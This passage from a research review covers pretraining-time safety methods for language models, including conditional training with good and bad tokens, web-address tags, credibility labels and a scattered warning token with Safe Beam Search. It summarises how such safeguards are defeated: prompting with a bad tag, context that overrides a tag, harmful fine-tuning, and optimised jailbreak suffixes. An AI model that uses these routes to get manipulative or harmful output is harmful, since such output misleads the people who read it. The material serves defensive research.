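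Finer tags reduced toxicity less than coarse ones. When Prabhumoye and colleagues gave a 357-million-parameter model the classifier's raw scores to two decimal places, such as 0.67, toxicity fell by 7%, compared with 36% when they used only two values, 0.1 and 0.5. The exact scores may have been too noisy to learn from, or each score may have appeared too rarely.

Researchers have since reused Korbak and colleagues' toxicity test. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025), for example, a Wikipedia address in the prompt served as the good token and also reduced toxicity. None of these studies repeated the original comparison of methods in a large modern model. But the effect is unlikely to be limited to very small models, because in the NVIDIA study the reduction was at least as large at 8.3 billion parameters as at 357 million.

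### What a classifier's mistakes leave behind

Suppose that 5% of passages in a corpus are manipulative, and that a classifier catches 80% of them while wrongly flagging 2% of the rest. Out of 10,000 passages, the tags would fall like this:

| Tag | Manipulative | Other | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | 400 | 190 | 590 |
| Good | 100 | 9,310 | 9,410 |

Under the good token, 100 of 9,410 passages are still manipulative, or about 1.1%. Deleting the flagged passages instead would leave the same 9,410, including the 100 manipulative ones the classifier missed. Tagging doesn't correct those misses, but it lets the model learn whatever it can from the 590 flagged passages.

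A classifier is most likely to miss calm manipulation, like the Russian article about the Kerch bridge, so the 100 missed passages would not be a random sample. The most skilful manipulation in the corpus would then carry the good token. A model that writes only after good tokens could avoid the leaflet's shouting and still learn subtler forms of manipulation.

Even a few labeling errors can matter a great deal. Rathi and Radford flipped some of their classifier's labels at random before filtering out medical text. When the error rate started low, a small increase made filtering much less effective, and further increases mattered less. They did not test tags, but a model learns from passages under a good token the same way it learns from passages a filter lets through.

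A developer can respond by setting a stricter threshold, and here tagging does have an advantage over deletion. If the classifier caught 95% of manipulative passages but wrongly flagged 20% of the others, only 25 of the 7,625 passages under the good token would be manipulative, or 0.3%. Deletion at this threshold would remove almost a quarter of the corpus. The loss can be larger in practice. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), three increasingly strict toxicity filters left 85%, 57% and 22% of the documents in a web corpus. Tagging keeps all of that text in training, which is presumably why Korbak and colleagues could use such strict thresholds.

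However, a strict threshold makes the bad token less meaningful. In the example, four-fifths of the passages marked with it would be harmless. The model would still learn facts and grammar from them, but it would learn little about what manipulation is. Any subject that is often flagged by mistake would also become rare under the good token. Transgender people may be one such subject, and the assistant would then have few good examples of how to write about them.

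Sentence-level tags can also miss manipulation. An insult usually fits inside one sentence, but an article can mislead through what the writer includes and leaves out, even if every sentence is accurate. A classifier that reads one sentence at a time would pass such an article. Korbak and colleagues found that tags on segments worked much better than tags on whole documents, but I would not expect that finding to carry over to manipulation.

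### What a model learns from the bad text

The evidence that marked examples help a model recognise bad text is mixed. In the NVIDIA experiment, the tagged 8.3-billion-parameter model was barely better at recognising offensive text than the filtered one, scoring 61.7 against 61.0. Filtering did slightly better on average across the smaller models. Prabhumoye and colleagues suggest that toxic sentences were unusual for the filtered models and therefore easy to pick out. But when they removed whole toxic documents from a small model's data without replacing them, its ability to recognise offensive text fell by 8%.

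Recognising that a text is unusual is also a fairly crude skill. After filtering, Rathi and Radford's models could tell medical text from other text almost as well as before, but they were noticeably worse at telling neurology from infectious disease. By analogy, a model that has read no propaganda might notice something odd about the leaflet without being able to tell a false deadline from an appeal to fear. A user who wants to know what is wrong with the leaflet needs that finer distinction. Tagging every kind of manipulation with the same bad token doesn't teach the distinction directly, but it does leave the examples in the data for the model to learn from.

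A tagged model can also serve as a detector. Keskar and colleagues reversed their model with Bayes' rule,

p(c | x) ∝ p(x | c) · p(c)

and asked which control code made a given sentence most probable. With good and bad tokens, a developer could likewise compare the probability of the leaflet after each one. The CTRL results suggest caution. For "Global warming is a lie." with a full stop, the three likeliest sources included a Reddit forum for conspiracy theories. Without the full stop, that forum dropped out and a forum for simple explanations came first. Keskar and colleagues warn that the method says nothing about whether a statement is true.

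Korbak and colleagues list falsehoods among the things people don't want from a model, but none of their three tasks measures them. A drop in toxicity is a change of style, so it gives no direct evidence about whether a model is honest or has learned the leaflet's story about the dam as fact.

### Asking for the bad text

The main worry about conditional training is that it produces a model that can write manipulative text whenever a user puts the bad token in a prompt. Prabhumoye and colleagues acknowledge that their own method produces toxic text if a user puts the toxic tag in front of a prompt. A model trained on unmarked propaganda can do something similar if a user gives it the first few lines of a leaflet, so compared with that model, the tag mainly adds convenience. The worry is more serious when the alternative is deletion, because with conditional training the developer has kept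 the manipulative examples and sorted them.

On a hosted service, the developer controls how text becomes tokens, so it can block the bad token by stripping it from users' input and setting its probability to zero in the model's output. This prevents the most direct way of eliciting bad text. It works less well for tags in ordinary English, because a user can type "This is a toxic post" or any paraphrase.

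Blocking the token also leaves the learned distribution in the model, where context can still reach it. Castillo, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Steerable by Design*, explain why with a formula. Let f be the kind of text, here good or bad. A model without tags has to guess f from the text so far:

p(next token | context) = Σ_f p(next token | context, f) · p(f | context)

Whoever writes the context controls the last factor. A few lines in the style of the leaflet raise the probability of "bad", and the model continues in that style. In Korbak and colleagues' attacks, the good token that should prevent this came before the prompt, in the same stream of text, and the attacker's words came after it. In their prose tasks, they also blocked the model from generating either the good or the bad token, so the whole reply depended on a single good token. This may be why the list of e-mail addresses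 worked so well.

Castillo and colleagues tried to fix this by keeping the tags separate from the text. In their three-billion-parameter model, a separate component called an encoder processes descriptions of the upcoming text. The part of the model that writes can use the encoder's output, but the text can't change that output. The model has 844 tags instead of two, each standing for a group of related features that the researchers extracted from another language model. A developer therefore doesn't have to decide before training which few qualities will matter.

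To test it, they steered models towards a concept and let an attacker add text to the instruction to remove the concept from the reply. When another language model wrote the attacks, the new model kept 92% of its original concept score. Two ordinary models of similar size that received the concept in their prompts kept 26% and 19%. Models of about 400 million parameters trained on the same data also did better with the channel than without it. So the position of a tag seems to matter a lot, at least for keeping a requested concept in a reply. The concepts came from a general benchmark, and keeping manipulation out of a reply is a different task.

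Castillo and colleagues repeated their data nearly ten times to reduce the amount of labelling, and estimate that labelling enough text for a single pass would take about half as much computing power as the pretraining itself. Korbak and colleagues had expected labelling to take little computing power, which is more plausible for two tags and a small classifier. The new model also scored a little lower than a comparable older one on general knowledge, 35.0% against 38.6%, which Castillo and colleagues attribute to the repeated data.

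A separate channel protects the tag from people who can only write prompts, but someone who controls the channel can ask for manipulation as easily as for anything else. When an attacker could write directly into the model's internal values, Castillo and colleagues' steering weakened about as much as ordinary methods did.

Blocking the bad token stops working once a developer releases the weights, because anyone can run the model without the block and prompt it with that token. Keskar and colleagues released CTRL with all its control codes and a code of conduct that they acknowledged had no legal force. A developer could delete the bad token from the vocabulary before release, but the rest of the network would still hold what it had learned, and a suitable prompt or a little fine-tuning would probably bring it back.

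Deletion gives only limited protection in the same situation. In Glarou and Jaggi's largest filtered model, about 100,000 tokens of medical articles were enough to return its predictions of medical text to the level of an unfiltered model. The protection lasted far longer in O'Brien and colleagues' filtered models, which were tested on questions about biological threats, so it depends heavily on the subject and the test. An attacker could collect 100,000 tokens of propaganda in an afternoon, but with a tagged model they could just type the token.

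## Web addresses as tags for the source

Good and bad tokens depend on a classifier, and classifiers for manipulation are not very accurate. A web address is a simpler tag. Every crawled page comes with one, using it requires no judgement about the text, and it stays the same when someone reclassifies the outlet, as happened to Voice of America. Addresses clearly help a model learn which texts belong together, but it is much less certain that they also help it learn which sources to trust.

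### Addresses first, plain text last

The best-known method is Metadata Conditioning then Cooldown (MeCo), which a Princeton group introduced in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. For the first 90% of training, every document starts with a line such as "URL: en.wikipedia.org". For the last 10%, the cooldown, the model trains on documents without this line. The loss counts only the document's own tokens, so the model learns to use the address but not to predict it, whereas Korbak and colleagues' models had to predict their tags.

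The cooldown matters because users don't start their questions with a web address. A 1.6-billion-parameter model trained with addresses throughout averaged 50.3% on ten standard tests when the prompts had none. A model trained without addresses averaged 55.7%, and a MeCo model averaged 56.7%.

The table compares ordinary and MeCo models at four sizes. The last two columns show results on one of the ten tests, TruthfulQA, whose questions are easy to answer with a popular falsehood.

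| Parameters | Training tokens | Average, ordinary | Average, MeCo | TruthfulQA, ordinary | TruthfulQA, MeCo |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 million | 160 billion | 51.5 | 51.7 | 39.2 | 37.9 |
| 1.6 billion | 160 billion | 55.7 | 56.7 | 35.2 | 38.5 |
| 3 billion | 160 billion | 59.2 | 59.8 | 38.1 | 36.4 |
| 8 billion | 80 billion | 57.8 | 58.4 | 35.2 | 35.0 |

An ordinary 1.6-billion-parameter model needed 240 billion tokens to reach the same 56.7% average, so MeCo saved a third of the data. That saving corresponds to a gain of only one percentage point. The group trained each model only once. When they repeated the last tenth of an ordinary run with different data, the average varied by about 0.1 points, so the gain at 1.6 billion parameters is probably real, but the 0.2-point gain at 600 million may not be.

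Training with web addresses doesn't reliably make a model less likely to repeat popular falsehoods, as measured by TruthfulQA. At 1.6 billion parameters, MeCo raised scores on all three web corpora tested, but scores fell at the other three model sizes.

### Real and invented addresses in the prompt

A developer can also put an address in front of the prompt after training. The Princeton group tried this with 1.6-billion-parameter models, generating 4,096 texts from each and scoring their toxicity with the classifier that Korbak and colleagues had used. With en.wikipedia.org in front, the MeCo model's toxicity was several times lower than that of an ordinary model with no address. The same address reduced the ordinary model's toxicity too, though by less. That model's training data presumably included the address in links and citations, so some of the effect does not require tagging.

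The choice of address also affected accuracy. On a commonsense test with no worked examples in the prompt, the MeCo model scored 54.7% without an address. It scored 60.9% when the prompt began with the address of Fact Monster, a trivia site, and 53.6% when it began with that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

The group then invented an address for each test, such as factquizmaster.com, without trying several to see which worked best. These addresses raised the MeCo model's average from 56.7% to 57.2% and barely changed the ordinary model's. For TruthfulQA, the test closest to honesty, the group invented factcheckfun.com, which raised the MeCo model's score by 1.6 points and the ordinary model's by 1.9, so the model trained on addresses got no extra benefit there.

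The addresses still worked after the cooldown, which is useful for tagging manipulative text. Training on 16 billion tokens of plain text had not erased what the model associated with them. The experiments did not test whether these associations also survive post-training.

### Why random strings worked as well

To find out what the model gets from an address, the group replaced every domain name with a random string such as "7dsjuj3a-olp0" and trained again. Pages from the same site still shared a tag, but the tag had no readable meaning. The average score was 56.7%, the same as with real addresses. Short topic labels written by another language model, such as "Technology leader biography", did almost as well at 56.6%. So the tag seems to help mainly by grouping related documents.

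The size of the groups of documents that share a tag matters. Keeping only the ending of each address, such as "org", raised the average to 56.2%, about half the gain from keeping more of the address. The paper suggests two explanations. The model may learn to give more weight to useful sources, or it may just organise its knowledge better without learning which sources are good. The experiments don't show which is right.

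Suppose a developer puts "low credibility" in front of every page from badly rated outlets. A person would read the phrase as a warning, but a model in pretraining treats it as a string that comes before certain texts and learns what those texts are like. If most of them are football reports and celebrity gossip, the tag will largely mean that kind of text. The loss rewards the model for predicting the text after the tag, whether or not the text is true. The English words may give the model a head start, because it has seen them elsewhere, but the hashing result suggests that this adds little to general accuracy.

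A single credibility tag would group a party newspaper, a seller of miracle cures and a satirical site together, although the first two mislead in different ways and the third doesn't mean to mislead. Tagging each document with its web address keeps these sources separate. It also lets the developer wait until after training to decide which addresses to use in prompts, and change the list when an outlet changes.

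Readable tags have one advantage over random strings, which is that people can invent useful new ones. An invented address can work only if its parts, such as "fact" and "quiz", mean something to the model, and the parts of a random string do not. The group measured only test accuracy in the hashed run, so it is unknown how well random strings steer toxicity or style.

A web address may not identify the source of propaganda. Most of the copied Chinese state text that Waight and colleagues found was on other websites, so an address tag would associate it with those sites rather than with the Chinese state.

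### Short prompts and long ones

Training with tags can make a model worse at working out what kind of text it is reading. Higuchi, Nishikawa and colleagues (2025) showed this in *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?*, using an artificial language in which they knew exactly what each tag meant.

The researchers generated strings from context-free grammars, which are sets of rules that replace each symbol with two or three others. Each string took five rounds of replacement, and each round used one of two rule sets, so there were 2⁵ = 32 possible grammars. A full tag identified the rule set for all five rounds, and a partial tag identified it for only the first one or three. Half of the training strings had their tag, and the other half had blanks in its place. The researchers then gave each model the beginnings of new strings, without tags, and counted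 how often it produced a valid ending.

| Rounds named by the tag | 5-token prompt | 10 tokens | 25 tokens | 50 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 81% | 83% | 82% | 83% |
| 1 | 80% | 82% | 88% | 86% |
| 3 | 7% | 88% | 88% | 86% |
| 5 | 0% | 74% | 83% | 82% |

Given five tokens of context, the models trained on detailed tags failed almost completely. Given 25 or more, the models trained on partial tags did slightly better than the model trained without tags. Full tags produced no clear improvement at any context length.

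The formula that Castillo and colleagues used to explain attacks on tags also explains this result. Without a tag, a model has to infer the kind of text from the prompt and continue it accordingly. A tag in training identifies the kind of text, so the model gets more training in continuing text and less in inferring its kind. The extra training in continuation helps when the prompt is long enough to make the kind of text easy to infer, but a short prompt requires an inference that the model has had little training to make.

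Higuchi and colleagues checked this by training small classifiers to predict the grammar from the model's internal state. After five tokens, the classifiers for the models with detailed tags did about as well as chance. After 50 to 100 tokens, they were nearly as accurate as those for the untagged model. Even with a long prompt, the tagged models therefore identified the grammar at best about as well as the untagged model, but they made better use of that information.

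Average prediction loss was nearly identical for all the models when the tags were absent, so a developer who monitors only the loss would miss the problem.

Real text reveals its source sooner than these strings do. A few words of the leaflet about the Lorvan dam are enough to suggest a leaflet. But a lot of manipulation is short, so a model trained with source tags might handle a full propaganda article well and miss the same trick in a one-line post. Training the model to predict its tags, as Korbak and colleagues did, might give it some of the practice it lacks.

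Results with real web pages are similar. Fan, Sabolčec and Jaggi (2025), in *URLs Help, Topics Guide*, trained 1.5-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web pages, with an address in front of 90% of them. When the test prompts included five worked examples, the model trained with addresses averaged 47.8%, against 46.7% for the model trained without them. With no examples, the scores were 46.9% and 46.7%. They also tested MeCo and found no gain over ordinary training. They suggest that different data, models or testing software may explain the difference from the original MeCo results.

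### Other tags, and tags at the end

Six months later, Fan and a partly different team tested more kinds of tag in *Beyond URLs* (Fan, Hashemi and colleagues, 2025), using the same model size and data. They also tried placing the tag after the document, so that the model has to predict it from the preceding text and the prediction counts towards the loss. The table gives the average score over nine tests, which was 46.7 for an ordinary model.

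| Tag | Before the text | After the text |
|---|---|---|
| Full web address | 47.7 | 46.8 |
| Quality score, 3 levels | 46.6 | 47.1 |
| Quality score, about 25 levels | 47.3 | 46.8 |
| Topic and format from a fixed list | 46.7 | 46.7 |
| Topic and format in free wording | 47.3 | 47.3 |

The differences are small, but the detailed tags did better when placed before the text. Models trained with addresses or fine-grained scores in that position needed 60 billion tokens to match an ordinary model trained on 100 billion. The best tags placed at the end reduced the number of tokens needed by only about 20%.

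The quality score is the closest measure in these trials to a credibility rating, although it measures educational value. Putting it before the text as a three-level tag had no benefit, which makes it less likely that a tag with two or three grades of credibility would speed up training. Coarse tags may still be better for steering, since Prabhumoye and colleagues reduced toxicity more with two values than with a classifier's exact scores.

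Putting the tag at the end instead trains the model to read a manipulative leaflet and then identify what it is, which is what a user needs it to do when asking whether something is propaganda. Models trained with fine-grained scores at the end did become very accurate at predicting them, though this apparently weakened their other abilities somewhat. But a warning at the end comes too late to affect how the model learns the claims, because the model has already been trained to predict each sentence of the leaflet without one.

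Fan and colleagues also studied writing style by training classifiers to identify, from a model's internal state alone, which of 13 Guardian journalists had written an article. The classifiers did best on models trained with web addresses or free-form descriptions of topic and format as tags. So source tags seem to help a model represent writing style, even though none of the tags described it.

#### Turning a tag up or down

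The earlier study included a way to strengthen a tag's influence. At each step, the model's untagged probabilities are adjusted by a factor γ:

p(x) ∝ p(x | no tag) · [p(x | tag) / p(x | no tag)]^γ

The tag has no effect when γ is 0, its normal effect at 1, and an exaggerated effect above 1. Descriptions of topic and format steered best. GPT-4o graded continuations on health out of 10, and the model trained on such descriptions scored 9.07 with γ at 1.5, compared with 7.66 for an ordinary model given the same description. The tag "Quality Score: 5" was less dependable. When it was added to history prompts, the model trained with quality scores scored 6.45, compared with 7.04 for the ordinary model.

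In one example, with a tag for a personal fashion blog and γ at 4, the model wrote that Julius Caesar was assassinated because "he wore too much jewelry", so a tag meant to change the style also changed the claim. With γ at −2, which pushes away from the tag, the model gave an ordinary political explanation. A developer could use a negative γ to steer away from a propaganda tag, so the tag would be useful even if nobody asked for propaganda. A single example is weak evidence, though, and pushing hard in either direction could distort facts.

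#### Tags on news articles

The closest trial to tagging news outlets is about geography. Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, pretrained models on news articles from four continents, with the web address, country and continent in front of each. They asked questions such as "Which agency releases census numbers?", changed the country given in the prompt, and counted how often the model preferred the right answer for both countries. Training with tags raised this from 21.4% to 24.1% of pairs at three billion parameters, and from 6.0% to 7.8% at one billion. Both models in each comparison had the country in the prompt, so these modest gains come from the tags in training.

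In a separate comparison of how well the models predicted news text, the address alone gave most of the benefit, and country and continent added little. This is encouraging for cases like Crimea, because a model could learn from addresses which sites write "rejoined" and which write "annexed". But Crimea differs from the census example, where each answer is right in its own country. A model that gave the Russian account after a Russian address and the Ukrainian account after a Ukrainian one would have learned which sources give which account, but it would still need another way to decide how to answer a user who gives no address.

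Mukherjee and colleagues also left one continent at a time out of training. The models were then worse at predicting that continent's news, with or without tags. Tags can't make up for missing text, so they would not fill the gap left by independent publishers that have blocked crawlers.

Source tags have also been used with much larger models than these. *Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) reports that StepFun put each document's content type, language, domain and source before its text when pretraining a model with 196 billion parameters.

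### Recognising a bad source and using it anyway

Language models increasingly answer questions from web pages they have just retrieved, which requires them to weigh sources. *The SMeL Test* (Ahdritz and Kleiman, 2025), short for Synthetic Media Literacy, measured whether they do. Ahdritz and Kleiman invented government agencies, crimes and disasters, so that no model could already know the answers, and had GPT-4o write about them in the style of sources ranging from Encyclopaedia Britannica to fan fiction and unsigned conspiratorial rants. Each document was labeled with its supposed source, and the prompt told the model being tested to disregard untrustworthy sources.

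The test has three tasks. In the first, only an unreliable document contains the answer, and the model should say that it doesn't know. In the second, a reliable and an unreliable document give different figures, and the model should use the reliable document's figure. In the third, the model summarizes both documents and should leave out claims found only in the unreliable one. The table shows error rates for the unsigned rants, which are the closest to the leaflet, with Britannica as the reliable source in the second and third tasks.

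| Model | Repeats the rant's answer | Fails to give Britannica's figure | Uses the rant in a summary |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.3 70B | 96% | 33% | 40% |
| GPT-4o | 99% | 11% | 21% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 47% | 3% | 8% |
| o4-mini | 100% | 3% | 27% |
| o3 | 100% | 2% | 42% |

The models could tell the sources apart but didn't act on the difference consistently. Most chose Britannica when they had a choice, and all could identify the better sources when asked. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro flagged a document as fan fiction in its reasoning, but still named a grant programme from the story in its final summary. Models that reason before answering did better overall, but larger models often did no better than smaller ones in the same family.

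The first task is a little harsh, because a model that repeated the figure with a clear warning about its source would apparently still fail. The second is probably too easy, because a rant and an encyclopedia article differ in tone. Ahdritz and Kleiman also used real articles, pairing Reuters with unreliable news sites and planting a contradictory detail in each. GPT-4o's error rate was 29% and Gemini's was 24%, compared with averages of 20% and 9% on the invented documents. Both articles in a real pair looked like news, as much propaganda does.

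These models are from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may do better on some of this, but a larger test gives reason to doubt that they will improve at weighing sources. Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026), in *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, asked 13 models, up to GPT-5, questions with numerical answers. They then told each model that a named news site had given a different number, and measured how far its answer moved. Across 132 sites, the size of the move had a correlation of 0.03 with the site's reliability and 0.07 with its popularity, where 0 means no relationship. Newer and larger models were better at moving towards true claims but no better at favouring reliable sites.

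Part of the problem is that the models don't use the information they have about a site's reliability. When a prompt made them rate each site first, their ratings correlated 0.41 with established reliability scores, and their answers then correlated 0.46 with their own ratings. A simple instruction thus made the models take some account of reliability without any new training.

Ahdritz and Kleiman trace the weakness to pretraining, where documents arrive without source labels and the model has to infer the source from style. They suggest conditional pretraining with addresses or document identifiers as a possible remedy, but have not tested it. This could plausibly help a model learn what a given source is like. I am more doubtful that it would help the model weigh one source against another, such as 4chan against Britannica. Training with addresses rewards a model for continuing each source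 in its own style, and the 4chan address made the MeCo model slightly less accurate, as if it were answering as a 4chan user. As Ahdritz and Kleiman note, models rarely see several documents on one subject together in pretraining, so they get little practice at weighing sources.

### Credibility ratings as tags

Nobody seems to have published a pretraining or continued-pretraining run that used credibility ratings or propaganda labels as tags. The closest work adds such labels later, during fine-tuning or in the prompt.

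*Not All Contexts Are Equal* (2024) describes models fine-tuned to use credibility labels on retrieved passages. A seven-billion-parameter model's rate of exactly right answers rose by 14.4% on average when correct labels replaced the retrieval system's guesses. However, passages were labeled high if they were known to support the answer and low otherwise, so the correct labels partly indicated the answer, which a rating of a news outlet would not do.

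Models react to credibility labels even without special pretraining. *Multi-Channel Mitigation of Source-Trust Shortcuts in Fact-Checking RL Agents* (2026) swapped "high" and "low" reliability labels and left the evidence unchanged. In 49 of 50 comparisons, the models adjusted their confidence and their decision to search further in the way the researchers wanted.

This responsiveness is also dangerous. When a prompt attributed a wrong answer to a "verified source", seven of the eight models in *Authority Bias in Language Models* (2026) abandoned 45% to 88% of the answers they had originally got right. If pretraining taught a model to rely even more on credibility labels in plain English, a propagandist could put one at the top of a page. A special token that the developer strips from outside text would be safer.

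A direct trial would not need much compute by the standards of the field. The Princeton group's 1.6-billion-parameter models each took about two days to train on 32 graphics processors, and reliability scores are already published for many news sites. The hashing result suggests comparing a model trained with real ratings as tags to a control trained with the same ratings shuffled among the outlets. If both models weighed sources equally well, the first would have learned nothing about credibility from the ratings themselves.

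## A warning token inside unsafe text

In *Safety Pretraining*, Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025) scattered a special token meaning "potentially unsafe content" among the words of harmful pages, so that their model would learn to expect the token wherever a text was harmful. A credibility rating, by contrast, comes before the first word and covers the whole page. The researchers also rewrote many harmful pages, which makes it hard to tell how much of their result comes from the token.

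### Scoring pages from 0 to 5

Maini and colleagues first wrote a scale to decide which pages were unsafe, with higher scores for less safe text.

| Score | Examples of what earns it |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing unsuitable for children |
| 1 | Mild swearing, a mention of alcohol |
| 2 | Minor insults, a brief mention of political or religious beliefs |
| 3 | Stereotypes, insults to social groups, moderate violence |
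| 4 | Slurs, extremist beliefs, conspiracy theories, detailed advice that could cause harm |
| 5 | Hate speech, threats, instructions for illegal acts |

The worst thing in a text determines its score. In the worked example, a sentence that calls for overthrowing a corrupt government gets a 4.

OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini produced reference scores for a sample of FineWeb pages. Two models that are easier to run on large datasets then scored the training data. One was Qwen 2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba that was given the same written scale. The other, a small classifier trained on the reference scores, read long pages in chunks and kept the highest chunk score. Each page's final score was the higher of the two models' scores.

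This procedure favours false alarms over misses. Among test pages that GPT-4o-mini had scored 1 or more, the pair also scored 95% at 1 or more. Llama Guard, a safety classifier from Meta, caught 10% of them and a profanity checker caught 3%. At a threshold of 3, the pair caught 75%. These figures measure agreement with GPT-4o-mini, not with people. Some of the small models that Maini and colleagues tried but didn't use were oversensitive. One gave a page of kindergarten Christmas worksheets a score of 3 for "illegal activity".

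The model they trained has 1.7 billion parameters. According to the model card for locuslab's *safelm 1.7b*, it was trained for 600 billion tokens on educational web pages, programming questions, mathematics and synthetic textbooks. Post-training used ordinary conversations and examples of how to handle harmful requests.

### What the model learns from scattered warnings

The program copies the first word of an unsafe text, then inserts the warning token before each later word with a probability of 5%. Safe texts never get the token.

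The leaflet about the Lorvan dam has 43 words, so it would get about two warnings on average, but about 12% of the time it would get none. The model would also have a 57% chance of reading the whole first sentence, which claims that the dam is cracking, before any warning. The token therefore can't work like a label that introduces a text. In *Beyond Safe Data*, Li, Tang and colleagues (2026) make the related criticism that a warning may come before the harmful part of a page, when the model has seen nothing to justify it.

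The model does learn to predict the token, because the loss treats it like any other. At the start of a new word, a perfectly trained model would give it the probability

p(warning next | text so far) ≈ 0.05 × p(text is unsafe | text so far)

The model assigns the warning token a probability of about 5% in plainly harmful text and close to 0 in plainly safe text. Anyone who can read the model's probabilities can therefore use the token to gauge how harmful the model predicts the text will be.

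Conditional training gives the developer a token for good text to put in front of a prompt. This method has only a warning token, and its absence is weak evidence of safety, since at a 5% rate, 20 words of unsafe text contain no warning 36% of the time. Blocking the token would only hide the warning. The developer could instead let the model write the token and replace any reply that contains it with a standard refusal. If the model had learned the 5% rate exactly, this would catch about 92% of harmful replies of 50 words.

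Maini and colleagues compared insertion rates of 3%, 5% and 10%, and 5% gave the lowest attack success rate. They attribute this to the signal being frequent enough to learn from without being too frequent. The test used harmful requests, so the best rate for another kind of text could differ.

### Safe Beam Search

Maini and colleagues used the gauge to control what the model writes. Their method modifies beam search, which builds several candidate replies in parallel and keeps the most probable ones. At each step, Safe Beam Search does the following:

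1. Extend each of the k current candidates with its N most probable next tokens.
2. Compute the probability of each extended candidate.
3. Look one token further ahead and record how probable the warning token is there.
4. Discard the half of the candidates with the highest warning probability.
5. Keep the k most probable candidates from the remaining half.

Suppose k = 2, N = 3, and someone asks what the water levy is for. The numbers below are invented, and a log probability closer to zero means the text is more probable.

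| Candidate | Log probability | Warning next | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| The levy pays for bribes | −3.6 | 2.4% | Discard as unsafe |
| The levy pays for repairs | −4.1 | 0.1% | Keep |
| The levy funds traitors | −4.4 | 3.1% | Discard as unsafe |
| The levy funds inspections | −4.9 | 0.2% | Keep |
| The levy pays for pumps | −5.2 | 0.1% | Discard as less probable |
| The levy funds lies | −5.5 | 1.9% | Discard as unsafe |

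Ordinary beam search would have kept "bribes" and "repairs". The safe version drops "bribes", even though it was the most probable continuation, and keeps "repairs" and "inspections".

The rule only compares candidates with each other, so it discards half of them even if all are harmless, and still keeps some if all are harmful. It also ignores whether a candidate is true. If officials really had spent the levy on bribes, the search would still steer the model away from saying so, as long as accusations of bribery were common in unsafe training text.

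### How much the search adds

The table gives attack success rates at three stages. The first column comes from prompts that a model completes before post-training, and the other two come from ordinary harmful requests. For the last column, Maini and colleagues trained the finished assistants further on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, because further training often weakens a model's refusals even when the data is harmless.

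| Model and decoding | After pretraining | After post-training | After mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary pretraining | 44.1% | 1.6% | 38.8% |
| Safety pretraining, ordinary decoding | 28.8% | 0.7% | 23.0% |
| Safety pretraining, Safe Beam Search | 11.6% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

All three look safe after post-training, but the differences reappear after a little training on mathematics. The drop from 38.8% to 8.3% is the paper's main result. Ordinary decoding accounts for 15.8 points of it, and the search adds the other 14.7.

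The token may contribute nothing to the first half. When Maini and colleagues added their rewritten datasets one at a time, the last step also reached 23.0%, with no mention of the token. So their evidence supports the token and the search together, not the token alone. Without the search, nothing uses the warnings the model has learned to produce.

They also asked whether a developer could wait until fine-tuning to add the token. This would be convenient because safety work still happens largely in post-training. The *Beam Model Technical Report*, for instance, describes training a separate safety model and using it as one of two teachers for the final model. The attack success rate after mathematics was about 8% with the token in pretraining and about 30% with the token only in fine-tuning.

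That gap probably overstates the effect of timing. Maini and colleagues say the comparison model had standard pretraining, which suggests that it also lacked the rewritten pages. A cleaner test would give both models the same rewritten pages and vary only when the token is introduced. Still, the direction of the gap is consistent with Korbak and colleagues' finding that early tags work better than late ones.

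The protection is weaker against deliberate attacks. Li, Tang and colleagues fine-tuned the released safety model on harmful requests with harmful answers. Its attack success rate rose above 75%, and was still above 60% with Safe Beam Search. The result may depend on which release they used, since the version name on the model card lists rewriting, refusals and moral education but not the warning token.

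Some of the harmful requests are for propaganda, such as a defamatory article about a president, so a lower rate may mean the model is less willing to write propaganda on demand. But the tests don't measure style or honesty, and a model could refuse all of these requests and still slant an ordinary news summary.

### When to begin

Sam, Goyal and colleagues (2026) studied timing in *When Should We Introduce Safety Interventions During Pretraining?*, using the same model size, corpus and methods. They trained models on safe text only until they introduced the warning token, the rewritten pages and the refusals, after 0%, 20% or 60% of the 600 billion tokens. A fourth model, labelled 100%, was never trained on these additions, which amounts to deleting all unsafe text.

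The best starting point depended on how the model generated its replies. Ordinary decoding here means sampling each token from the ten most probable.

| Test | Safest start, ordinary decoding | Safest start, Safe Beam Search |
|---|---|---|
| After pretraining | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After post-training | 20% or 60% | 0% |
| After mathematics | 20% | 0% |
| Optimised jailbreak | No clear difference | 20% or 60% |

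The search probably did best with the earliest start in the first three tests because it relies on the model's estimate of whether a warning comes next, and that model had the most practice making the estimate. Ordinary decoding doesn't use the estimate, and in that case starting with a period of safe text seems to help. Sam and colleagues suggest that later safety training can then build on the model's general knowledge of language and the world.

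The jailbreak result is harder to explain. The test attached a string of characters to a harmful request, after optimising the string for 500 steps to make the model begin its answer with "Sure". With the search on, the models that started at 20% or 60% resisted much better than the one that started at 0%. A developer worried about deliberate attacks might therefore choose a different start than a developer worried about the effects of customers' harmless fine-tuning.

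#### Inside the model

Sam and colleagues also tested how cleanly the models separated safe from harmful text internally. They recorded the last layer's values after the models processed each of 500 safe and 500 unsafe texts, trained a linear classifier on those values, and tested it on new texts. They scored it by AUC, the probability that the classifier ranks a random harmful text as more harmful than a random safe one. An AUC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1 is perfect separation.

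The model that had warnings from the start did best. Without the token, starting early helped only slightly. But the base models' scores were all between roughly 0.78 and 0.82, so even the model trained without unsafe text separated the two kinds fairly well. GPT-4o-mini also supplied the labels for this test, and scores designed to imitate GPT-4o-mini's determined where the token appeared, so the tagged models had in effect been trained for the test.

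#### Refusals and general knowledge

A model can look safe by refusing everything, so Sam and colleagues also sent harmless requests. Under ordinary decoding, models with an earlier start complied slightly more often. With Safe Beam Search, they refused slightly more often, but the answers they gave were more helpful.

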